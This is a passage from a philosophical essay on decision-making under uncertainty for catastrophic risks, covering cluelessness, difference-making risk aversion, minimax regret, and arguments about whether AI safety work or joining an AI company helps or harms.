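Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when no evidence favours any of them. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. If I know only that a book's cover is a single colour, the chance that it is red seems to be one half when the options are "red" and "not red", but much lower when the options are all the colours. Greaves answers that some restricted version must be sound, even if nobody has yet formulated it. Medical statisticians, for instance, usually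 start from a neutral assumption of this kind before looking at trial results. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* adds that invisible high stakes do not undermine ordinary judgements of expected value, and that what matters is a separate question from whether anyone can keep track of it.

The harder cases, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness, are those where there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Malaria nets prevent children's deaths, which affects the size of the population. There are serious arguments that a larger population would be bad and serious arguments that it would be good, and the effect may be bigger than the benefit to the children themselves. These arguments aren't mirror images of each other, so nothing justifies treating them as evenly balanced. (*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes the distinction between simple and complex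 cases, and concludes that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.)

Greaves explores the idea that people in this position should use a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose reasonable estimates of *q* run from 0.2 to 1.5 in a million. Try is then worth anything from 6,400 lives saved to 4,000 lost. On a lenient rule, an option is permissible unless some other option beats it on every estimate. The fund may then choose Try or Elsewhere but not Idle, because Elsewhere always beats Idle. On a strict rule, an option is permissible only if nothing beats it on any estimate, so none of the three is permissible. If the long-run effects of malaria nets are uncertain too, Elsewhere no longer beats Idle on every estimate, and the lenient rule may also permit doing nothing.

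*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) goes further and argues that nobody is justified in preferring any act to any other because of its total consequences, counted impartially. To justify such a preference, people would need reason to expect that a perfectly informed reasoner's calculation would favour the act they prefer. But they can imagine the far future only in crude categories, and some possibilities haven't occurred to them at all, so any precise estimate would be arbitrary. If this is right, people can't justify preferring either trying or doing nothing about a catastrophic risk by appealing to total consequences. They can still act on compassion or a rule against dishonesty, according to DiGiovanni, and some may want to save their resources until they know more.

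A common objection is that the unknown good and bad effects should cancel in expectation. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing whether the effects are good or bad on balance doesn't make them symmetric, since discovering one new possibility changes what we should think about the others. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that people face the same difficulties in everyday decisions and aren't clueless there. DiGiovanni answers that people understand everyday matters well or have a record of success with them, and that they have neither advantage when predicting the far future.

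That answer seems fair, but it also limits the argument. A fund that aims only to protect people alive now mostly needs to know about the next few decades. One participant in *AMA* suggests that unforeseen possibilities may matter little over 10 to 50 years. Cluelessness is a more serious problem for the argument from future generations, which depends on effects thousands or millions of years away.

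### The doomed climber

Some people think they can tell that an attempt would do more harm than good. *AI safety: a climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2025) describes a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk would help her climb higher without preventing the fall, and she would then probably die instead of breaking a few bones.

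They argue that safety measures for AI may be like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

1. **Certain failure.** A safety failure will occur. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. **Getting worse.** The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. **Comparison.** With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails than without them.
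4. **Common decency.** If we expect an act to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

The premises require only that higher falls are worse on average, so a high fall onto pillows could still be better than a low one onto spikes. The argument also doesn't count against safety measures in general, because some don't increase the danger they guard against. Sterilising surgical instruments doesn't make the instruments more dangerous over time, and locking a door doesn't make burglars more powerful.

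Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject certain failure and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Merely having fewer disasters isn't enough, because that postpones the next one to a time when AI is more powerful. Against the optimists, the paper gives three reasons why safety is unlikely to keep up:

- *Bottlenecking*: every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people or devices, such as regulators, programmers and off switches.
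- *The perfection barrier*: hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, whereas damage needs no precision.
- *Equilibrium fluctuation*: even if AI's power to protect keeps pace with its power to harm, harm will sometimes get ahead by chance. If Superman and Lex Luthor both keep getting stronger, one bad day for Superman is enough, and the later it comes, the worse it will be.

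Those who favour mitigation accept that the climber will fall but want to put a net under her. The paper argues that nets have the same weaknesses as other safety measures, and that undoing damage is usually harder than preventing it, just as flattening a ripple in a pond takes much finer control than throwing the stone that made it. Mitigation can also change when failures happen, which can increase the expected damage even if the AI's average power at failure stays the same. If damage grows with the square of an AI's power, a failure at power 5 does 25 units of damage, while an even chance of failure at power 2 or power 8 does 34 on average. The paper concedes that handles fixed to the rock could be a good idea, because they make climbing safer and give the climber something to grab as she falls.

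Holists say that the first failure isn't all that matters, because people might learn more from a bad fall than from a slight one. The paper argues in reply that if chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb, but acknowledges that it has no decisive answer to someone who thinks one serious accident would end all climbing for good. Other holists think the benefits of AI along the way could outweigh even a final disaster. The paper considers this view too speculative to gamble on.

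The best holist reply involves a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first attack will be the much bigger one on the town, but obviously you should still save the village. The paper treats this as a challenge to the comparison premise. It seems to me to be a counterexample to "getting worse", because the first disaster is bigger but the world is better. The paper replies that nobody can be sure that an AI Armageddon will come whatever we do. A superintelligent AI might ignore us, as we ignore ants. And saving people on the way could make the end come sooner, if AI that seems safe attracts more investment.

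### How much depends on certain failure

The case against trying depends mostly on failure being certain. In the fund's terms, certain failure sets *p* at zero, so any danger at all makes the attempt worse than inaction. Suppose a low fall does 1 unit of harm and a high fall does 100, and that without chalk the climber is sure to have the low one. If chalk gives her some chance of reaching the top safely, and the top is worth nothing in itself, she needs a better than 99% chance for the chalk to be worth giving. If reaching the top is worth 100, just under 50% is enough. The value of the top makes no difference only when she has no chance of reaching it.

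Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne discuss someone who would try for safety even with a very low chance of success, because the alternative is an existential catastrophe. They aren't convinced, and compare this to throwing darts at a shrinking bullseye surrounded by hazards. That is a good reason to doubt that the attempt is worth making, but the judgement depends on the probabilities and stakes, which could also favour trying.

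A further difficulty is how to define failure. It is easy to believe that AI will one day cause 10,000 deaths, but people could learn from that and change course, so it needn't be the failure that matters most. If "failure" means the end of humanity, no one could learn from it, but it is much harder to defend the claim that it is certain to happen. There is also a limit to how much worse a fall can get once it is fatal. According to a footnote in the paper, an AI could do worse than kill everyone, but if there is a maximum level of damage, the argument applies only until the climber reaches a height that might be fatal.

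One online reader of Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne asked whether their argument simply assumes its conclusion. Another objected that it overlooks the main measure many safety advocates want, a pause or halt to AI development. The second objection is strong because a pause keeps the climber where she is, so it doesn't fit the comparison premise.

AI safety techniques are more likely to fail together if they share weaknesses, though joint failure is still not certain. If five techniques each failed one time in ten, independently of one another, all five would fail together only once in 100,000 times. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) warns that the techniques may not be independent. Many rely on feedback from people or other AI systems, for example, and these could all break down if checking a task is not much easier than doing it.

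Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the related argument in *AI Survival Stories* that preventing small accidents may raise the risk of extinction, because an accident could frighten people into banning dangerous research. Sterri and Skjelbred find this appealing but doubt that it is permissible to let serious harm become more likely for such an uncertain benefit. They also point out that companies could pass off a small accident as a fixable glitch, that a huge one might come too late, and that there may be no warning. They would rather use the unrest that follows when AI replaces workers to build support for a ban. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they want to make use of accidents that happen anyway, and don't support causing or allowing accidents.

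Svarc (2025) objects in *Defending Alignment* that *AI Survival Stories* fails to show that extremely powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that their points were meant to lower the probability of successful alignment, and don't prove that it will fail. This is more reasonable than claiming that failure is certain, but a lower chance of success isn't enough to make it a mistake for the climber to use chalk.

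### Joining an AI company to make AI safer

People who work on safety inside AI companies face the question of whether their own work could make things worse. Former employees of OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as a stated aim. The company develops AI while warning that it may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. It calls this "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers at the frontier who care about safety. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in 2025, conceded that some of the ethics "can get complicated". One critic replied that he had ignored the obvious option of opposing a company that may be doing more harm than good. The critic thought he could achieve more as a lobbyist or diplomat, working for a treaty to rein in all the companies in what the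 critic called a "suicide race".

Much of this disagreement is about the word "regardless". If other companies would build the same systems just as soon, then a cautious company adds little danger, and its safety research is mostly a gain. If its products push rivals to move faster, *q* could easily exceed *p*. DiGiovanni contrasts people working on AI risk who say they have weighed all the consequences and the work is good in expectation with those who say they have no clue, but are doing it "because no one has offered something better". DiGiovanni thinks the second group will be more open-minded when a better option comes along. Carlsmith's critic believes a better option already exists, so showing that the job is better than doing nothing would not be enough to answer him.

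## Measuring an act against doing nothing

People who work on a catastrophic risk rarely find out whether they helped, whereas a donor who pays for malaria nets can be fairly sure that the nets saved some children's lives. Many donors care a great deal about this difference, and some prefer the nets even though they accept that reducing the risk has higher expected value.

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, describe a donor, Evie, who has $1,000 to give. She believes preventing early extinction is so valuable that it offers the most expected good per dollar. But the chance that her $1,000 will decide whether humanity survives is perhaps one in a trillion trillion, so she is drawn to a global health charity instead. Another donor, Mustafa, thinks malaria nets are slightly better than deworming, but he wants to divide his money between them. He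 thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run, and splitting the gift cuts the chance that he achieves nothing to perhaps 25%. Greaves and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence that real donors think like this is anecdotal.

Evie and Mustafa might say that they are averse to risk, like Pettigrew's birdwatcher. But a donor can be averse to risk in how well the world goes or in how much good she does herself. Greaves and colleagues call the second kind *difference-making risk aversion*. A donor who has it prefers to make a smaller but more certain difference, even when a less certain one has an equal or somewhat higher expected size.

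Aversion to risk in how the world goes favours Try when only present lives count, but aversion to risk in the fund's own difference favours Elsewhere, which saves 2,000 lives while Try almost certainly changes nothing. Suppose the fund values its difference at the square root of the lives it saves. Elsewhere is then worth about 45 and Try, with *q* = 0, about 0.09. Try would need a chance of success above one in 2,000 to be the better option, compared with one in four million if the fund maximised expected value.

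"Making a difference" can also mean being the person who does the deed. In another of the paper's cases, Abdullah and Jacinta both see a child drowning, and there is room for only one rescuer. Abdullah would carry out the rescue better, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the rescuer, which obviously isn't concern for the child. Greaves and colleagues therefore measure the difference an agent makes as how good the outcome is if she acts, minus how good it is if she does nothing. By this measure, Jacinta does better to let Abdullah jump.

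Even so, someone who wants to make a large difference may have strange wishes. Jon is about to join a rescue after a landslide. If the landslide is severe, he will save six people and 14 will still die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will die. He would make a bigger difference in a severe landslide, so he hopes it is severe. This hope is ugly but harmless, since Jon can't choose how severe the landslide is. Wanting to make a large difference leads to worse choices only when people don't know what their options will achieve.

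In symbols, the difference that option A makes in a state of the world *s* is

D(A, s) = V(A, s) − V(Idle, s)

where V is the value of the outcome. An agent who maximises the average of D ranks her options exactly as expected value does, because she subtracts the same baseline from all of them. The baseline matters only when she gives large gains less than their full weight, or losses more.

### Turning down a better prospect

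Stochastic dominance is a good test of whether someone's choices serve the world because it is such a weak requirement. Tarsney points out that, without uncertainty about the rest of the world, it doesn't even require preferring a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving ten.

Difference-making risk aversion fails this test in a case that Greaves and colleagues call "Swap and sweeten". A fair coin determines how good the world will be if the agent does nothing, and *x* is a small bonus.

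| Option | World's value, heads | World's value, tails | Difference made, heads | Difference made, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + *x* | 0 | 20 + *x* |
| C | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

A and C both give an even chance of 10 or 20. They differ only in which side of the coin brings which outcome, and that doesn't matter to someone who cares only about the world. B is the same as C with a bonus on tails, so it is better than C and therefore better than A. Comparing the chances of reaching each value gives the same result. A and B are both certain to yield at least 10, and both have a 50% chance of yielding at least 20. Only B can yield 20 + *x*, which it has a 50% chance of doing, so B stochastically dominates A.

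In the last two columns, however, A is sure to make a difference of 10, while B makes no difference on heads. If the agent values the difference she makes at its square root, A is worth √10, or about 3.16, and B is worth half of √(20 + *x*). She therefore prefers A whenever *x* is below 20. (A footnote in the working paper mistakenly gives the threshold as 2.5.) At *x* = 19, she still chooses A, even though A leaves the world at 10 or 20 and B leaves it at 10 or 39, with even chances in both cases.

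B looks bad to her because it helps only on tails, when the world would otherwise be at zero, and does nothing when the world is doing fairly well anyway. Work against catastrophes is similar, because it can avert a catastrophe only if one was coming.

Greaves and colleagues conclude that difference-making risk aversion can't be pure benevolence, which they define as preferring better outcomes because they are better. They don't call this aversion wrong, since morality may include more than benevolence. In the published version (Greaves et al., 2024), they also accept that people can think in terms of making a difference and still be truly benevolent if they take care to avoid these traps.

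### Two people who play safe

The attitude can also do damage when several people share it. Rio and Renzo each choose between Safe and Risky. Safe saves two lives for certain but does a small harm, equivalent to losing *x* lives. Risky saves four lives or none, with equal probability. The two gambles always have opposite outcomes, so if both men choose Risky, one saves four people and the other saves nobody.

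Two choices of Risky are therefore certain to save four lives. Two choices of Safe are certain to be worth less, at 4 − 2*x*. (The working paper's table misprints this as "44 − 2x".) But if each man values the difference he makes at its square root, he prefers Safe whenever *x* is below 1. If *x* is 0.9, both choose Safe and achieve the equivalent of 2.2 lives saved, when they could have been sure of saving four.

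Benevolent people can get in each other's way for other reasons, as when two friends who want to have lunch together go to different restaurants because each guesses wrongly where the other will go. A phone call would solve the friends' problem, but Rio and Renzo could discuss their choices and still both choose Safe, because neither wants to risk being the one who saved nobody. Greaves and colleagues prove that people with the same probabilities and the same scale of value don't get stuck like this if they all maximise expected value. The combination of choices with the highest expected value is then stable, because nobody can improve on it by changing only their own choice.

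They admit that the argument isn't conclusive, because someone could deny that benevolence has to work well in groups. Rio and Renzo could also avoid the problem by caring about the difference they make together. But it is hard to say why the group should include only the two of them, and if it includes everyone, they are again caring about how the world goes.

Some donors are bothered more by unknown probabilities than by small ones. Trials show roughly how well malaria nets work, whereas estimates for preventing engineered pandemics are closer to guesswork. On reasonable definitions, an aversion to not knowing the odds of making a difference oneself doesn't violate stochastic dominance, but it causes the same trouble in groups. Suppose a ball will be drawn from each of two urns, and Bussaba and Rochana each choose an urn to bet on. Bussaba wins if the ball from her urn is black, and Rochana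 wins if the ball from hers is red. One urn has 50 balls of each colour, and a win there saves ten lives. The other has an unknown mixture, and a win there saves slightly more. If both choose the same urn, exactly one of them wins, so they are sure to save more people if both choose the unknown urn than if both choose the known one. But if each has a strong enough dislike of not knowing her own chances, both will choose the known urn.

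### When the fund would rather do nothing

Difference-making risk aversion can also favour doing nothing. Ignoring what the $10 million could do elsewhere, suppose *p* is one in a million and *q* is half that. Of two million equally likely futures, 200,000 end in catastrophe if the fund stays Idle. If it chooses Try, it averts two of those catastrophes and causes another, which leaves 199,999. Because nothing else is at stake, Try stochastically dominates Idle.

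The fund may still prefer Idle. Suppose it weights the harm it does two and a half times as heavily as the good. The two catastrophes it averts count as +2 and the one it causes as −2.5, so Try scores −0.5. Any weight above two makes the total negative. The fund therefore does nothing, and the world faces a higher risk than if it had tried.

A trustee who answers that causing a catastrophe is worse than allowing one is making a separate claim about the ethics of harm, which risk aversion doesn't establish. A preference for Elsewhere over Try is easier to defend. Unless the fund takes account of its uncertainty about the rest of the world, neither option dominates the other, so a benevolent fund could choose either.

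The preference for Idle also appears with more realistic numbers. *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a report by Laura Duffy for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, models several kinds of charitable project, including their chances of doing harm. One of its rules, which Duffy developed with a colleague, Hayley Clatterbuck, applies Buchak's risk-weighting to the difference a donation makes instead of to the state of the world. Under this rule, even slight risk aversion makes the riskier existential-risk projects worse than doing nothing. The more conservative projects remain better than doing nothing under slight aversion, but not under moderate aversion.

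A choice between saving ten people for certain and a gamble on saving 1,000 shows how much aversion this takes. Someone who maximizes expected value takes the gamble if its chance of success is above 1%. If someone insists on at least a 3% chance, the rule advises them against every existential-risk project in the report.

Duffy acknowledges that many of the inputs are guesses, and the results above also depend heavily on what counts as making a difference. They count only catastrophes that a donation prevents. If lowering the probability of a catastrophe also counts, projects that are likely to help and unlikely to backfire do well even for quite cautious donors. But a donor who values a lower probability in proportion to the lives at stake is close to maximizing expected value.

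### Reasons to care about one's own difference

Difference-making risk aversion may still be a useful rule of thumb for people who care only about how well the world goes. A donor can estimate roughly how many lives a gift of malaria nets will save, but she has no idea how much value the universe will contain afterwards, so it may be best to concentrate on what she can estimate. Similarly, children may be better off if parents look after their own than if everybody tries to look after all children equally.

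But the rule leaves out how the world would go without the donor's help, which matters when her gift does good only if things are going badly. In "Swap and sweeten", B would not dominate A if an unrelated coin decided whether B worked. A donor choosing between nets and deworming may be able to ignore any connection between whether her gift works and how the world would otherwise go, but the fund can't, because Try does good only in futures that would otherwise end in catastrophe. Tarsney argues that, given background uncertainty, a long shot can dominate a surer option even without such a connection.

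Greaves and colleagues suspect that many people really want their lives to be meaningful. A donor who has saved hundreds of children has done something significant with her life, while one who gave up just as much to prevent an extinction that was never coming may feel that it was for nothing. Greaves and colleagues find this desire understandable but doubt it is coherent. If the meaning is supposed to come from being benevolent, it is odd to seek it by choosing what is worse for the world. They call the result a "semi-egoistic halfway house".

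A defender could reply that people object to other people's long shots too. Suppose a rich donor moves millions from feeding malnourished children to improving conditions on insect farms, despite believing that insects have only a 1% chance of feeling anything. Many people would be appalled, and not because they worry that the donor's life will lack meaning, so the objection needn't be selfish. But they would object mainly because the children lost their food, which means they are comparing the insect project with the programme it replaced. Their objection may support Elsewhere over Try, but it doesn't support Idle.

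Another possible defence is that actually causing something good has special value, as opposed to making it more likely. People often judge this way, for example when they condemn a drunk driver who kills a child more than one who happens to get home safely. Taken at face value, the principle gives Jacinta a reason to jump in ahead of Abdullah. To avoid that, a defender could say it matters only that somebody makes a difference. But then Rio has no reason to mind if Renzo is the one who saves the four people.

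Snowden (2015) offers a more modest defence of playing safe. He argues that risk aversion is unjustified when people give for the sake of others, so a one-off gift should go to a single charity. But he accepts that someone who gives every year may lose the motivation to continue, and that playing safe in the short term can be a reasonable way to prevent this. That seems right for individual donors, but the argument is weaker for a fund, which can replace disheartened trustees.

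Considering many choices together can also weaken the case for playing safe. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that over a long series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer always to take the option with the highest expected value. This is persuasive for Mustafa if each of his gifts has an independent 50% chance of doing good, because he is almost certain to have done some good after 20 of them. But a donor who makes 50 gifts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe, still has a 99.995% chance of averting none, so the length of the series won't reassure someone who can't accept that prospect.

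### A bias towards inaction

In *Better difference-making views*, St Jules (2024) has considerable sympathy for something like difference-making risk aversion but objects to measuring every other option against inaction, because doing nothing is just another option if only consequences matter.

The special treatment of inaction has practical effects. Suppose acting and not acting are equally likely to lead to a tornado, through some chain of events that nobody can foresee, but they do so in different states of the world:

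| | State *a* (50%) | State *b* (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 (tornado) | 1 (no tornado) |
| Act | 1 (no tornado) | 0 (tornado) |
| Difference made by acting | +1 | −1 |

Each option has a 50% chance of a tornado, so someone who cares only about the outcome has no reason to prefer either. But an agent who gives the −1 more weight than the +1 will do nothing. If she gives it double weight, she will act only if acting also brings a separate benefit worth more than a third of a tornado's harm. Yet acting stochastically dominates doing nothing if it brings any separate benefit at all.

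Unforeseeable effects do not cancel out if the agent gives more weight to the distant disasters she causes than to those she prevents, even though they may cancel out in expected value, as Greaves argued. They could then easily outweigh the direct benefit of almost anything she might do, including buying malaria nets. This attitude was supposed to justify Elsewhere, but it would lead her to choose Idle.

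St Jules adds that the attitude makes people stick to their existing plans. Suppose the fund has already arranged to Try, and measures other options against carrying on. Across two million futures, switching to Idle would prevent the one catastrophe that Try causes but allow two that Try would have averted. With the same weight of two and a half on harms, the switch scores 1 − 5 = −4, so the fund carries on. Two funds with the same options, evidence and values can therefore act differently, because each keeps the plan it started with.

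One repair St Jules proposes is to measure each comparison in both directions and take the difference. Try scores −0.5 against Idle, and Idle scores −4 against Try, so Try wins by 3.5. In the tornado case, the scores are equal and the agent is indifferent. But if the extra weight on harms is a fixed multiple, as it is here, this repair restores expected value. Try beats Idle whenever *p* is greater than *q*, whatever the weight.

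Another repair is to discount large gains and large losses equally. Averting a catastrophe then counts as much as causing one, so Try again beats Idle whenever *p* is greater than *q*. Elsewhere can still easily beat Try, because saving 8 billion lives no longer counts four million times as much as saving 2,000. This seems close to what Evie wants, and it makes her less fanatical about tiny chances of enormous gains. But with enough discounting, she would still choose A over B in "Swap and sweeten", so stochastic dominance remains a problem.

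St Jules's third proposal, "statewise sorting", solves that problem. The agent sorts each option's outcomes from worst to best, then compares the worst with the worst and the best with the best. In the tornado case, acting and not acting now match exactly. In "Swap and sweeten", A improves on doing nothing by 10 in both comparisons, while B improves on it by 10 in the worst outcome and 10 + *x* in the best, so the agent chooses B. The fund would choose Try, because Try has one fewer catastrophe among its outcomes. As St Jules concedes, this gives up part of the appeal of difference-making. The fund now compares a catastrophe in one possible future with a catastrophe in another, rather than asking what its act would change in any one future.

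### What counts as doing nothing

Doing nothing can mean different things, although the discussion so far has treated it as one definite option. In a talk also called *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves suggests that for a donor it means something like keeping the money in the bank or spending it on very expensive coffee. The difference could matter to a fund focused on catastrophic risks, because money in the bank can still pay for a better attempt next year.

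A different problem arises if a donor has a standing order to pay for malaria nets or a pandemic programme. If she does nothing, the payments continue, so doing nothing is Elsewhere or Try, and she has to act in order to be Idle. It would be strange if a forgotten bank instruction determined which of her gifts make a difference. She could instead define the baseline as giving nothing, but that is only one of the things she could do with her money, and she would need a reason to treat it as the baseline.

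The baseline might also be how things stood before the act. Some people think there is value in things getting better, just as a life that starts badly and ends well seems better than one that declines, even if both contain the same total happiness. But averting a catastrophe mostly keeps the world as it was, so even a successful Try would make hardly any difference against this baseline.

Greaves and colleagues accept the baseline for the sake of argument. They add that if "doing nothing" has no coherent meaning, or has no moral significance, that counts against any preference that depends on it. An obvious way out is to compare the options directly with each other, but they warn that this can make preferences run in a circle. Suppose there are three equally likely states, and three programmes that save the following numbers of lives:

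| Programme | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Green | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Blue | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Red saves two more people than Green in one state and one fewer in each of the other two. Someone who minds one large shortfall more than two small ones therefore prefers Red to Green. By the same reasoning, she prefers Green to Blue and Blue to Red.

St Jules considers using a random choice among the options as the baseline, since this favours none of them. But it isn't clear how to count the options, since pressing a button with the left hand and pressing it with the right could be one option or two. In a comment from April 2026, St Jules adds that if the options are tiny muscle movements and moments of thought, a random series of them would achieve nothing, so the baseline would in practice be doing nothing again.

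Another proposal is to use each option in turn as the baseline. This treats all the options alike, but it can reverse the preference that the approach was meant to explain. For example, suppose one option saves one life for certain and another has a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million. Compared with the gamble, the sure option will almost certainly save one more life, but it has a tiny chance of saving nearly a million fewer. Someone who gives disproportionate weight to large losses may therefore choose the gamble. The ranking of two options can also depend on whether a third is available, so the fund's choice between Elsewhere and Try might change if Idle were unavailable.

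The baseline could also be the best outcome that any available option would have produced. An option can then match the baseline or fall short of it, but it can't make a positive difference. A fund that stays idle while a preventable catastrophe happens falls short by 8 billion lives. A fund that tries to prevent a catastrophe when there was none to prevent falls short by the 2,000 lives it could have saved by doing something else.

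## Regret as a rule and as a feeling

When an option falls short of the best available outcome, decision theorists call the gap regret, although nobody has to feel it. The decision regret of option A in a state of the world *s* is

R(A, s) = Best(s) − V(A, s)

where Best(s) is the value of the best outcome that any option on offer would have produced in that state.

The rule of minimax regret goes back to a 1951 paper by the statistician Leonard Savage. *Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2018) defines a version in which the agent finds the largest regret each option could produce in any state, then chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. The agent needs a list of the possible states, but not their probabilities. This makes the rule attractive for catastrophic risks, because a fund would rarely have a figure for *p* or *q*.

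### The fund's largest regrets

Trying might avert a catastrophe, make no difference, or cause a catastrophe. The table gives the regret of each option in each case, counted in lives.

| Option | Try would avert a catastrophe | Try would make no difference | Try would cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 8,000,000,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Elsewhere | 7,999,998,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Try | 0 | 2,000 | 8,000,002,000 |

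Suppose first that Try can't backfire, so we can ignore the last column. The largest regret is then 8 billion for Idle, just under 8 billion for Elsewhere and only 2,000 for Try, so Try is easily the best option under this rule. Many people seem to reason like this when they say they would rather waste some money than find out too late that it could have saved everyone.

With the last column included, Try has the largest regret of all, because the fund would lose 8 billion lives and also miss the 2,000 that Elsewhere would have saved. Elsewhere now wins, by 2,000 lives over Idle and 4,000 over Try. (Its lead over Idle disappears if the people saved from malaria would die in the catastrophe with everyone else, but Try still comes last.)

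Under the rule, a one in 10³⁰ chance of a backfire counts against Try as much as a one in three chance. If no backfire is possible, the rule favours Try even if its chance of success is one in 10³⁰, whereas expected value favours it only if that chance is above one in four million. Adding a single far-fetched danger can therefore change the rule's advice from reckless to timid, and a trustee can get either answer by choosing which dangers to list.

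Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, stress that decision makers have to specify the possible states in advance. The fund could leave out states that are too unlikely to matter, but then it needs probabilities after all. If *p* is one in a million and *q* is half that, a cut-off that keeps the success and removes the backfire has to fall between *p* and *q*, and nobody knows them precisely enough to place it there.

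It seems more sensible to use probabilities from the start. With *p* at one in a million and *q* = 0, the average regret is about 2,000 lives for Try, 8,000 for Elsewhere and 10,000 for Idle. These averages differ by exactly as much as the expected values do, because Best(s) is the same whichever option the fund is assessing. *Regret in Games* (Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin, 2026) describes it as a basic result about single decision makers that if regret lowers their utility in proportion to its size, it does not change their choices.

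Regret does change the choice if large regrets matter disproportionately. Suppose the fund minds each regret in proportion to its square. It then prefers Try to Elsewhere whenever *p* is above about one in 16 trillion, still assuming no backfire. It chooses Try even at *q* = 0.9 in a million, where Try saves fewer lives on average than Elsewhere. The fund that took the square root of the difference it made needed a chance of success above one in 2,000. Both funds could call themselves cautious, since the square-root fund fears achieving nothing and the regret-squaring fund fears missing a chance to save everyone.

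### Options that change the ranking of others

Someone with $10 can buy one $10 lottery ticket or two $5 tickets. They could also burn the money, but as Gulko and Leung point out, most people would agree that this shouldn't affect which tickets they buy. Under minimax regret it doesn't, because an option that is worse than another in every state is never the best one. For the same reason, the fund can remove Idle from its table without changing the regrets of Elsewhere and Try.

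However, adding an option that would be best in some state can change the ranking of the others. Suppose Try is an anti-pandemic programme that can't backfire. The fund then receives a second proposal, for a programme against nuclear war. It can afford only one, and each has a tiny chance of saving all 8 billion people.

| Option | Try would avert a pandemic | The second programme would avert a war | Neither would make a difference |
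|---|---|---|---|
| Elsewhere | 7,999,998,000 | 7,999,998,000 | 0 |
| Try | 0 | 8,000,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Second programme | 8,000,000,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

Before the second proposal arrived, nothing the fund could do would have stopped the war, so Try's regret in the middle column was 2,000 and Try won. Now both programmes have a largest regret of 8 billion, and Elsewhere wins because its largest regret is 2,000 lives lower. Learning about the second programme therefore makes the fund drop the pandemic programme, even though it funds neither.

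The fund does have more to miss once there are two programmes, as a defender could point out. But that is a strange reason to buy malaria nets, since a fund that buys nets is sure to miss both chances. Most serious funds would consider several catastrophes, so they can expect this problem all the time.

People's choices can depend on what else is on offer in ways that minimax regret doesn't explain. In an experiment that Gulko and Leung describe, 36% of 106 people chose a good pen over $6 in cash. When the experimenters offered another 115 people an ugly pen as well, the share choosing the good pen rose to 46%. Hardly anyone wanted the ugly pen, but it made the good one look better. This effect shows how people choose, but it would be a poor reason for a fund to prefer one programme to another.

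### A use in climate policy

Some researchers apply minimax regret to real policy problems where experts disagree about which model to trust. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, combined published assumptions about society, the climate, the damage from warming and the cost of cutting emissions into 100 models. They worked out the best emissions policy for each model and then tested every policy in all 100 models.

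The policy with the smallest maximum regret (the minimax policy) ends net carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. A policy that maximises expected welfare, with every model treated as equally likely, ends them nearly thirty years later. Under the minimax policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the models and never exceeds 2.6°C. Across all the policies, it averages 2.6°C and can reach 5°C.

The rule favours fast cuts because emitting too much carbon causes far more regret than emitting too little. For an error of about 500 billion tonnes, the average regret is about four times as large, and the maximum is about fifteen times as large. The largest regrets come from models in which warming does lasting damage to economic growth.

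This is good evidence that doing too little could be the worse mistake in climate policy, but the result depends on which models are included. Rennels and colleagues say they had few models of the cost of cutting emissions, and could explore uncertainty about that cost much less than uncertainty about damage. The regret from acting too much may therefore look smaller than it is, just as Try looks better when the fund leaves out the backfire. The policies in their study also can't change as people learn more, while real governments can speed up or slow down.

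### What people feel after a bad choice

Felt regret depends on what people believe they missed, and so partly on what they find out. In an example from Battigalli and colleagues, Bob has to accept or reject a job before he knows whether a better one is available. The gap between the two jobs is the same whether or not he will find out later, but his choice can change. If he will find out, and hates regret enough, he rejects the job. If he will never find out, he accepts it, because he can't feel regret over a better offer he never hears about.

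In 1982 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people about two investors. Mr Paul considers moving his shares from company A to company B but doesn't, while Mr George moves his from B to A. Each then learns that he would be $1,200 better off if he had done the opposite. Gilovich and Medvec report in *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret* (1994) that 92% of respondents thought George would feel more regret. The usual explanation is that people find it easier to imagine not having done something they did than having done something they didn't. Feldman calls the effect "widely-replicated" in *What is normal?* (2019).

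If this applies to the fund, trustees would feel worse about a failed Try than about doing nothing. But the answer may depend on how the experimenter describes the choice. *What You See is What You Regret*, by Petrova, Madibekov and colleagues, points out that Paul could regret deciding to stay, and George could regret failing to leave things alone.

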